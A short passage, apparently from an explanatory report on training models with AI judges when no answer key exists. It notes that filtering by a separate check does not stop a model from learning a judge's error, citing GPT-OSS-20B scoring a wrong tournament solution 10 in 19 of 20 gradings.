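A developer without an answer key could rank the solutions by comparison and train on the winner only if it also passes a separate check. This would filter out batches that the judge identifies as bad, but it would not stop the model from learning a mistake like the one in the tournament problem, where GPT-OSS-20B gave the wrong solution a 10 in 19 of 20 separate gradings.
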